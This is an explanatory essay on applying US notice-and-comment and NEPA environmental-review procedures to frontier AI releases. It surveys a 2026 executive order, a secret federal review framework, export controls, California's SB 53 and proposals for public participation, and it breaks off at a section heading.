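# Notice-and-comment procedures for deploying powerful AI systems

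## How public comment and environmental review work

Notice and comment is a procedure in which a decision-maker publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before deciding. US federal agencies use it to make binding regulations. Environmental review is a related procedure in which a federal agency studies a project's likely effects and publishes its findings before building, funding or approving the project. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, is among those that have proposed taking public comment before AI systems go into use.

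In a typical case, a company has finished a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and wants to put it on sale in two weeks. Someone has to decide whether the public learns of the model before then, whether anyone outside the company can object, who reads any objections, and whether objections can delay the sale. Most of the terms used to debate these questions come from two American statutes, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. Neither applies to the company's decision because of how each statute works.

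### Making a rule under section 553

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act governs ordinary rulemaking. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the notice must state the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". A more recent version, on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, also requires a link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. The agency keeps the proposal, supporting documents, comments and final decision in a public file called the docket.

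The law professor Richard Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, describes two requirements that judges have added for the notice. It must "adequately foreshadow" the final rule, so an agency that changes its proposal substantially after reading the comments risks losing in court. It must also identify the data and analysis on which the agency will rely. A side effect of the first requirement is that agencies try to settle the main issues before they publish anything, because a nearly final proposal is the safest to defend. A similar requirement for AI would push developers towards opening comment on a model they had already finished.

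During the comment period that follows, anyone interested may send "written data, views, or arguments". The agency may also hold a hearing but usually need not. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the period, and people disagree about how long it should be. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory office, describes one such disagreement in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The council gave the public 30 days to comment on the withdrawal of its own regulations, and one commenter asked for at least 90 more. The council refused, saying the question was narrow and not technical.

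The statute requires the agency to publish a "concise general statement" of the final rule's "basis and purpose". The courts have raised this standard too. Pierce reports that the statement must respond adequately to all well-supported comments that criticise the proposal, or a court may reject the rule as arbitrary and capricious. The duty to answer an objection therefore depends on how well supported it is, not on how many people made it.

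An agency that answers an objection does not have to accept it. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,385 submissions on its withdrawal, of which about 90,123 were form letters from organised campaigns and about 457 were unique comments. The council summarised the arguments, replied to them, concluded that none changed its view of its own legal authority, and adopted the rule without changes. In a parallel proceeding, the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) drew more than 6,600 comments, and the department made some changes in response, such as restoring to regulation the procedures by which state, local and tribal governments join a review.

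A substantive rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, and people it harms can ask a court to review it. Pierce writes that judges always let a regulated firm challenge a rule that imposes costs on it, but often turn away an individual who would have benefited from a rule the agency declined to issue. If the same pattern held for AI, a developer could sue over a condition on releasing its system more easily than a member of the public could sue over the lack of one.

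### The exemptions

Large areas of government fall outside this procedure. Section 553 does not apply at all to matters involving "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", or to matters relating to agency personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. Agencies can also skip notice and comment for interpretive rules (which explain what an existing law means), general statements of policy, and rules about their own organisation or procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explains that none of these three types legally binds the public. Congress can exempt other matters, but only by doing so expressly in a later statute.

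The remaining exemption, good cause, allows an agency to skip notice and comment if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must state its reasons in the rule.

These exemptions would apply to much of AI policy. The military exemption would probably cover rules for models that the armed forces use. An agency that issued voluntary testing guidelines for developers could call them a statement of policy. If researchers found that a class of models could do serious damage, an agency might well have good cause to restrict those models first and take comments later.

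Agencies sometimes claim several exemptions at once. The Department of the Interior did so in July 2025, when it replaced most of its environmental regulations with a handbook, effective immediately. It argued that the old regulations were procedural, that they merely interpreted a statute, and that it had good cause because the government-wide regulations they supplemented no longer existed. It issued the change as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments, and published its answers to the comments in February 2026. The department considers this "functionally equivalent" to ordinary notice and comment, citing a 2020 Supreme Court decision.

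A paper posted by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) disputes that reading of the law. If comment afterwards were as good as comment before, agencies could let every rule take effect first and would never need to show good cause. The timing of comment matters for AI too, because by the time comments closed on a model already on the market, people would have been living with its effects for weeks and the developer would have customers who depended on it.

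### Reviewing a project under NEPA

Section 553 covers rules, while NEPA mostly applies when an agency is about to decide on a particular project, such as a dam, a pipeline or a timber sale. The current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), sets up three levels of review.

1. **Categorical exclusion.** The agency has already determined that a category of actions normally has no significant effect on the environment. An action in that category needs no environmental document.
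2. **Environmental assessment.** The agency foresees no significant effect, or does not know whether there will be one. It writes a concise public document of at most 75 pages, which supports either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full statement.
3. **Environmental impact statement.** The agency reasonably foresees a significant effect. It writes a detailed statement of up to 150 pages, or 300 if the action is extraordinarily complex.

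A full environmental impact statement describes the foreseeable effects, including those the agency could not avoid, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. It also compares a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The law allows two years for a statement and one year for an environmental assessment.

Anyone adapting environmental review for AI would have to consider two of its lesser-known provisions. First, an agency choosing the level of review may use any reliable data source, and it need not do new research unless that research is essential to the choice and obtainable at reasonable cost. This works tolerably well for river flows and bird counts, which other people have measured for decades. A new AI model has no such record, and its developer holds most of the test results. The second provision lets a project's sponsor write the assessment or statement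 under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents, which requires staff with enough expertise to write one themselves.

NEPA requires an agency to examine and disclose a project's environmental effects, but leaves the decision to the agency. The agency can find that a project will do damage, describe a less harmful alternative, and still approve the original plan, although other statutes may forbid the damage. NEPA's influence comes from the embarrassment of publishing bad news and, for decades, from the risk that a judge would find the environmental impact statement inadequate and stop the project.

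### What changed in 2025

The Supreme Court sharply reduced that second risk on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. As Howe recounts in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, a group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line, finding that its economic and transportation benefits outweighed the environmental effects. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. A federal appeals court threw out the approval because the board had not adequately considered the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

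The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in the opinion, which the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Courts must now give agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers and in how much detail, and an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that even when a statement is defective, a court can send the analysis back to the agency without cancelling the approval in the meantime.

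Three justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground, and their reasoning matters more for AI. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the board had no power to refuse a railway because of harms from what other people would do with the oil it carried, so it did not need to study those harms further. Many of the harms people fear from AI models also depend on what customers and strangers do with the models. Lawmakers who wanted a review to cover such uses would have to give the reviewing agency the power to refuse or restrict a release because of those uses.

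For its first half-century, NEPA did not require agencies to invite public comment. The comment periods came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 under a 1977 executive order from President Carter. Those regulations required agencies to circulate a draft impact statement and take comments on it before writing the final version. President Trump revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025. The Council concluded that without the order it had no authority to bind other agencies, and it removed the regulations effective 11 April 2025. It made the removal final on 8 January 2026.

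NEPA still requires an agency to ask for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies when it announces that it intends to prepare an impact statement. Congress added this requirement in 2023. The Department of the Interior reads it as the only point at which NEPA requires public comment, and no longer requires its bureaus to take comments on drafts. Its two main reasons are that a mandatory comment period on every document could make the statutory deadlines harder to meet, and that the early stage is when nearby residents can supply facts the agency lacks.

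Other agencies have set different rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission still gives the public 45 days to comment on draft statements, according to Bracewell's *Another Big Week for NEPA* (2025), whereas Interior aims for 30 days if it takes comments at all. Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* (2025) explains that the Departments of Energy and Transportation also made public comment on drafts discretionary, except for some transport projects covered by other laws. Many agencies can now choose whether to publish a draft at all, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026). Guillén's *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed changes to its own procedures in June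 2026.

Agencies still invite comment on some drafts. Interior lists a timber project in Oregon and a road reconstruction in Yellowstone National Park among the reviews on which its bureaus have chosen to take comment. A voluntary comment period is still weaker than a required one, since nobody can insist on it if the agency doesn't want comments.

People who comment at the start of an environmental review can tell the agency what to study, but they cannot criticise findings that do not yet exist. For an AI model, early comment would mean asking the public which dangers to test for. Comment on a draft would mean showing people the test results and the developer's conclusions while the release could still change. The most important detail in a proposal for public comment on AI is whether it calls for early comment or comment on a draft.

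### Commenting on a rule and commenting on a release

Much of the debate about AI uses the phrase "notice and comment", which comes from rulemaking and does not fit perfectly. The Administrative Procedure Act divides agency decisions into rules and orders, and it treats licensing decisions as orders. A rule typically sets requirements for everyone in some class from a certain date, while a licence allows one applicant to do one thing. Section 553 requires agencies to let the public comment on rules, so an agency granting a licence must do the same only if some other law requires it.

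A model release resembles a licence because it concerns one product from one company, and much of the useful evidence is about how that product behaves. A hospital association could draw on its members' experience to comment on a general rule about testing medical advice, but it would need access to the model or detailed test results to comment usefully on a particular release. An agency can also write a rule once and leave it in place for years, while a release procedure starts again with every new model and perhaps with every large update.

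Several American procedures do take public views on single products or projects:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes notice of applications to build or run a reactor, and people whose interests the reactor would affect can ask for a hearing.
- The Environmental Protection Agency takes comments on applications to sell pesticides with new active ingredients. It can also do so for experimental-use permits, which allow limited field trials, when a trial has regional or national significance.
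- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration takes comments when a manufacturer asks for a temporary exemption from a vehicle-safety standard, for instance to build a car without a steering wheel.

All of these companies need an agency's permission to proceed. The application gives the public something definite to comment on, and the agency can refuse it or attach conditions. AI developers need no general federal permission to release a model. A law requiring public comment on releases would have to either create a permit requirement or make the company collect and answer the comments itself. The second arrangement would be new, because the company would be judging objections to its own product.

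*Assembling Accountability*, a report by the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments across several fields and finds ten components common to them. It lists public access and public consultation as separate components. A developer could give the public access without consulting anyone by publishing a long safety report on the day of release. It could also consult a few community groups in private and publish nothing.

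### When a private release involves the government

Section 553 governs rulemaking by federal agencies, so it does not apply to a private company's decision to sell a model. NEPA also binds only agencies, and it applies only to a "major Federal action", which the U.S. Congress defines as one subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility". The definition excludes non-federal actions with little or no federal funding, and those with little or no federal involvement where an agency cannot control the outcome. A company that trains a model with its own money and releases it without a permit therefore falls outside both laws, even if the release has large consequences.

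A government decision can trigger section 553 or NEPA. If an agency wrote binding testing standards for all frontier models, section 553 would require it to take comments on them unless an exemption applied. If a company needed a federal permit to build a data centre, the agency might have to review the construction under NEPA, including its effects on land, water and electricity. After *Seven County*, the agency could very probably treat the later behaviour of models trained there as a separate matter.

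A new law on releases would also have to define "release", because developers usually deploy AI systems in stages. A developer's own staff often use a model first, to write software or run experiments. Selected customers or outside testers may get it next, under contract. The company may then offer it to the public through an app or an interface that other firms build into their products. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

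A comment period before public sale would come too late to prevent harm that began inside the company or with its first customers, but one before internal use would come when even the developer knew little about the model. NEPA's drafters faced a similar timing problem, and the statute now defines a proposal as the stage at which an agency has a goal, is actively preparing to decide, and "can meaningfully evaluate its effects". A frontier model probably reaches that stage after the main safety tests and before the first outside customer gets access, although the company's own engineers may already have been using it for weeks.

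## What must be disclosed today before an AI model is released

As of December 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the United States without consulting the public. Neither federal nor Californian law gives the public a right to comment on a particular release or requires the company to answer comments. The company may have to publish some documents by the day of release, and it may choose to show the model to the federal government some weeks earlier. The table sets out the British arrangement and the main American ones, including the export controls that the US government used against two models in June 2026.

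| Arrangement | Who learns what | When | Public comment | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Federal agencies get access to the model, then selected "trusted partners" do | Up to 30 days before the trusted partners | None | Officially, only the company |
| US export controls | The company receives a letter from the Commerce Department | At any time, even after release | None | The Commerce Department, by requiring a licence |
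| California's SB 53 | The public gets a safety framework and a transparency report; a state office gets risk summaries and incident reports | Transparency report by the day of release | None, but anyone can report a serious incident | Only the company; the law has no approval step |
| UK testing | The AI Security Institute tests the model | Before release | None | Only the company |

### The June 2026 executive order

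The federal framework began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for working with developers and a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. That process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have crossed it.

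Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to trusted partners. It can work with officials to choose these partners, who get the model early partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, although some press accounts describe the period as ending with public release. The order sets no minimum period, so two days of access would satisfy it.

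The order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that gave dangerous medical advice or screened job applicants unfairly would not become a covered model for either reason.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order's closing provisions also rule out any right that a private party could enforce in court against the government, so a patients' group or a civil-rights organisation could not use the order to sue officials who skipped a review.

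The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the classified criteria will not go through the public notice and comment that usually accompany federal standards, and that developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify. Section 553 probably did not require a comment period here, because a nonbinding framework looks much like a general statement of policy, which is exempt. The government could also have tried to use the exemption for military functions, given the NSA's role.

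Companies may still find it hard to refuse. Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that does so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expect that if most developers join, the voluntary terms could become a standard that everyone has to meet. That standard would be binding in practice, even though the public would never have had a chance to comment on it.

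### The unpublished framework

The agencies completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies.

That feedback is the closest the framework came to a comment period. Three of the companies most likely to use the framework saw a draft and could ask for changes. There was no public docket, and the administration has not published the companies' requests or its replies, both of which would have been public in a rulemaking under section 553.

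An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House presented it to industry the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that only participating companies would get the details. The executive order does not require publication.

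Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who described the meetings for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

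The limit on employees' access is unusual because disclosure rules seldom cover use inside the company. It may come late, though, for a model that employees already use. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights are published. For these, only a review before release could prevent the spread of a dangerous capability.

Critics immediately objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and argued that the country could not regulate such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported.

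### Attempts to get the framework published

Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the effort. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, noted that the signatories came from both left and right. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute.

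The letter's signatories wanted the government to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", though they accepted that it might have good reasons to withhold some portions. They also wrote that the government should develop the framework transparently, but they did not propose a comment period on the framework or on individual models. The letter is therefore evidence of broad support for publishing the rules of review, but not for notice and comment before each release.

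The signatories' reasons overlap with the usual case for public comment. They argued that a government with first access to frontier models has the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access, and that the public should be able to oversee how officials use that power. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to capture, meaning control of a public procedure by a well-resourced interest, and could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Gold reports that the administration had generally left such developers out of its discussions, although a few smaller companies attended the August meeting. The signatories also wanted Congress to see the framework while it considered its own legislation.

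With publication alone, a security researcher could still write to officials to show that the benchmarks overlooked a kind of attack, or a small developer could explain why it could not afford the storage requirements. But the officials would have no duty to reply.

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to exemptions. It sued on 1 September for information about the framework, the legal authority behind it and the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

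The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A small news site gives the details in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. It supplied an index that describes each record without revealing its contents:

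- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on three grounds, one of which was national security.
- A draft executive order dated 24 May, also seven pages, is the record that the government cited for its legal authority. It withheld the draft as a privileged internal document.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, almost all of them emails, that identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government argued that these names came from confidential customer lists.

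The index still discloses a little. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. The framework is only seven pages long, which makes it harder to believe that the public could learn everything important about it from a few press reports, or that companies have detailed instructions.

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is easy to accept for the benchmarks, which could show a hacker which capabilities the NSA worries about, but less obvious for procedural details such as how long a review lasts or which official signs off. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the case documents it reviewed, and no public version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

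### How the government restricted two models in June

Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The executive order doesn't give officials that power, but the government used a different power ten days after the president signed it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, or making them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal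 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so the public learned of it from the company.

The broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Forlini writes that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the model's debut on 9 July, and worked with Anthropic on stronger security before its models returned.

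The episode shows that a "voluntary" system can still leave developers subject to mandatory licensing. Section 3(c) of the executive order limits only its own section, so its promise not to create a licensing requirement did not affect export law. For almost three weeks, Anthropic needed a licence to offer two of its products to foreigners, and the government held no public proceeding before or after imposing that requirement. Businesses that depended on Fable 5 therefore had no public record in which to report their losses, nor did people who thought the models should stay offline for longer have one in which to make their case.

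If the danger was urgent, the department could have had good cause to skip an advance comment period. Urgency is a weaker justification for secrecy after the restrictions ended.

In late September the White House added another voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports on the controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball mentions no role for public comment.

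### California, New York and Illinois

California has the most developed American law on disclosure to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. A committee of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to make developers accountable.

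The law requires two main publications. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large frontier developer must post a framework on its website explaining how it handles specified risks, and must follow that framework. Any frontier developer, large or not, must also post a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an existing one.

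The legislature's analysis describes that report as due before deployment, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and the law firm Steptoe gives the same timing. A company can therefore post its report on the morning of the launch. If California required the report even a month earlier, people could object while the company could still change its plans, although it would still have no duty to answer them.

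Other information goes to the state instead of the public. Morrison Foerster explains that every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days.

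Members of the public can also report such incidents, as Steptoe notes. These summaries describe no other formal way for outsiders to contribute under SB 53. Unlike public comment, reporting requires that an incident has already happened, so a nurse who read a model's transparency report and expected it to cause a critical safety incident would have nothing to report yet.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the companies' claims. The public benefits from the disclosures but has little part in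 the checking.

How much anyone learns will depend on decisions that California is still making. According to Singer and colleagues, these include which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. If the state accepts vague frameworks, readers will learn that a company tests for dangerous capabilities but not what result would make it hold a model back. Singer and colleagues also argue that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

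Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Such laws would make it easier to add a comment procedure later, because they require companies to write the kind of documents that useful comments depend on.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute works with leading developers to test frontier models before deployment. Levi and colleagues describe this as a more established government role than the one in the American framework, though it is also voluntary. In both countries, the testers see the model before the public does.

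The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, with significant penalties for those that fail to comply. By contrast, American officials working under the June order can only ask companies to cooperate. The AI Act does not open individual models to public comment.

Data-protection law adds another form of consultation in both places. Levi and colleagues write that if a company's impact assessment finds that a deployment would leave individuals at high risk, the data-protection authority may expect the company to consult it before deploying.

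## The case for requiring notice and comment before deployment

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, sets out a detailed procedure for giving the public a say before an AI system goes into use, using NEPA as one of its models. An algorithmic impact assessment is a written study of an automated system's likely effects on people, which an organisation completes before using the system. The AI Now version adds a public comment period and a right to challenge a poor assessment.

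### AI Now's procedure, step by step

The proposal covers public agencies. A police department that wanted software for predicting where crimes will happen would go through five steps:

1. The department reviews the software before acquiring it, while it can still negotiate the contract or drop the idea. The duty also covers gifts and grants. The data company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for nothing, which made the system less visible to the city council.
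2. It publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", then the software's purpose, reach and timetable. It adds its own assessment of likely errors, bias and harm to affected communities, and a plan for giving outside researchers access.
3. The public comments. The department can take comments on everything at once or hold separate rounds, for instance settling the definition first.
4. Anyone who thinks the department hid a system, or let the vendor keep too much secret, can go to an oversight body or a court if the department has not fixed the problem after the comment period.
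5. The department renews the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. If nothing significant has changed, a minimal update is enough.

The fourth step is stronger than anything in NEPA, which leaves the final decision to the agency. Reisman and colleagues wanted a challenge to be able to block the use of a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". They acknowledged that environmental review, their model, had by no means solved environmental degradation, but they wrote that it had a reputation for making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and for informing the public.

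Much would depend on definitions, since a broad one could force an agency to assess its spell-checker and a narrow one could leave out the software that assigns children to schools.

None of this applies to a private company's release of a model. Reisman and colleagues contrasted their plan with the data-protection assessments that companies and public bodies in Europe must carry out but do not share with the public.

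### Extensions to private and frontier models

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes how the idea spread after 2018, including to Canada, where the government adopted a checklist version for its own agencies. AI Now later turned its attention to the private market and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell drugs and medical devices. Its report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) called approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage at which a regulator can intervene. The report left open who most needs information about AI products, but listed candidates including consumers, journalists and civil society groups.

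*Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, is probably the closest anyone has come to public participation in frontier releases. Based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, it recommends an approval gate for foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products), with the burden of proof on the developer. Affected people could contribute during design, during trials before sale, or at approval, as patient representatives already do at the FDA. The paper lists options ranging from an ordinary public consultation to a jury of members of the public, but does not choose among them.

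Other plans require approval before deployment but give the public a smaller role. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a bill under which a new federal office would review independent audits and issue deployment permits. Each permit application could have a public docket, as applications for pesticides and reactors do.

AI companies have also proposed pre-deployment checks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two such plans. OpenAI's would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testing ran past a deadline. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan wants notice and comment when an agency revises the binding rules behind such tests, partly to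 prevent regulatory capture, but does not propose it for individual models.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that elected representatives, rather than the public, review government systems before deployment. The executive branch would describe a system's users, permitted uses and safeguards, and Congress would vote on each deployment.

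Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a full comment period, with a duty to respond to comments, before every frontier release. Advocates of one would have to borrow from arguments for related ideas. Four such arguments support different parts of the procedure.

### A say for the people exposed

The argument from consent is that people who bear a risk are owed a say in whether others impose it on them, and buying decisions cannot give that say to people who never buy the product. Someone who distrusts a new chatbot can decline to use it but still be harmed as a patient if their hospital shuts down because a criminal used the same model to break into its computers.

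The best-known appeal to public consent is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from left and right.

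The Statement supports comment periods less than it first seems to. It concerns a technology whose development its signatories want to prevent for now, and it specifies no procedure for measuring public buy-in. A comment period would measure it poorly, because people choose whether to comment and agencies do not count comments as votes. A vote or a representative survey would measure consent better.

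Polls show wide support for caution. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, polling by the statement's own organisers found that 64% agreed with them and 5% favoured the status quo. According to a reader's comment under plex's 2025 forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, the 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Tech Policy Press's *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* cites a figure of 97% of Americans in favour of regulating AI. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, more than half of voters in the 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

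None of those questions was about having a say in particular releases. People can want strict rules and still prefer to leave decisions about each model to experts. The closest figure is about notice. According to MedTech Dive, a patient representative told an FDA advisory committee that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know when AI played a part in their care. Hickok and Rotenberg are writing about legislation. They object to the off-the-record meetings on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer organised for senators in 2023, and want the next Senate to work in public.

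The consent argument gives people a decent claim to be informed and heard, but it doesn't show that they want to file comments in a docket for each model.

### What outsiders know

A developer can test only for harms that it has thought of and knows how to measure. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues) describes the same problem in older kinds of assessment. An environmental study may measure the pollutants in a river but not the illness or inedible crops that people downstream experience. The paper identifies a distinct risk that AI assessments will settle on numbers that are easy for organisations to handle but only distantly related to the harm.

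People close to a system can sometimes fill that gap. Reisman and colleagues observe that judging software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend requires understanding how judges and police officers enter information and use the score, as well as the mathematics. Court staff know how the software is used in practice, but the vendor may not.

Data & Society's *Start Here*, a guide for city agencies and product teams, came out of 18 months of trying out conversations with people affected by a system. It gives the example of a pavement without dropped kerbs, where people in wheelchairs notice the problem first, but fixing it also helps parents with pushchairs and delivery workers. The guide reports that the conversations brought up "essential insights" before deployment. However, this is the experience of the people who designed the method, and they say it doesn't measure a system's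 effects. The method also involves much more than inviting written comments. It includes two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation, plus interpreters, childcare and payment for those who come.

NEPA provides some experience as well. In a news story republished by MarketBeat, a conservationist named O'Brien recalls a dispute over herbicides in a forest. The US Forest Service had maintained that the effects on people and red alder trees were not a problem, but a court made it redo the analysis, and it eventually had to write a new impact statement. O'Brien also co-chaired a group of hunters, loggers, ranchers and others with competing interests that advised on restoring aspens on a mountain in Utah, and thought that involving the public had improved the research. In the herbicide case, however, the agency looked again only because a court made it, and since *Seven County* courts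 have had to defer more to agencies.

Local knowledge is harder to apply to a frontier model, which isn't tied to a particular place. A teacher who reads that a new model reasons better than the last one can say little about it. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a related point, that the FDA mostly assesses devices for narrow purposes, while foundation models are general. A notice would have to name intended uses, such as marking essays or summarising medical records, before teachers and nurses could add much. The institute suggests considering real-world trials before approval, which would give people more than a document to comment on. The argument is therefore strongest for specific uses and weakens as the system becomes more general.

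### Having to answer in writing

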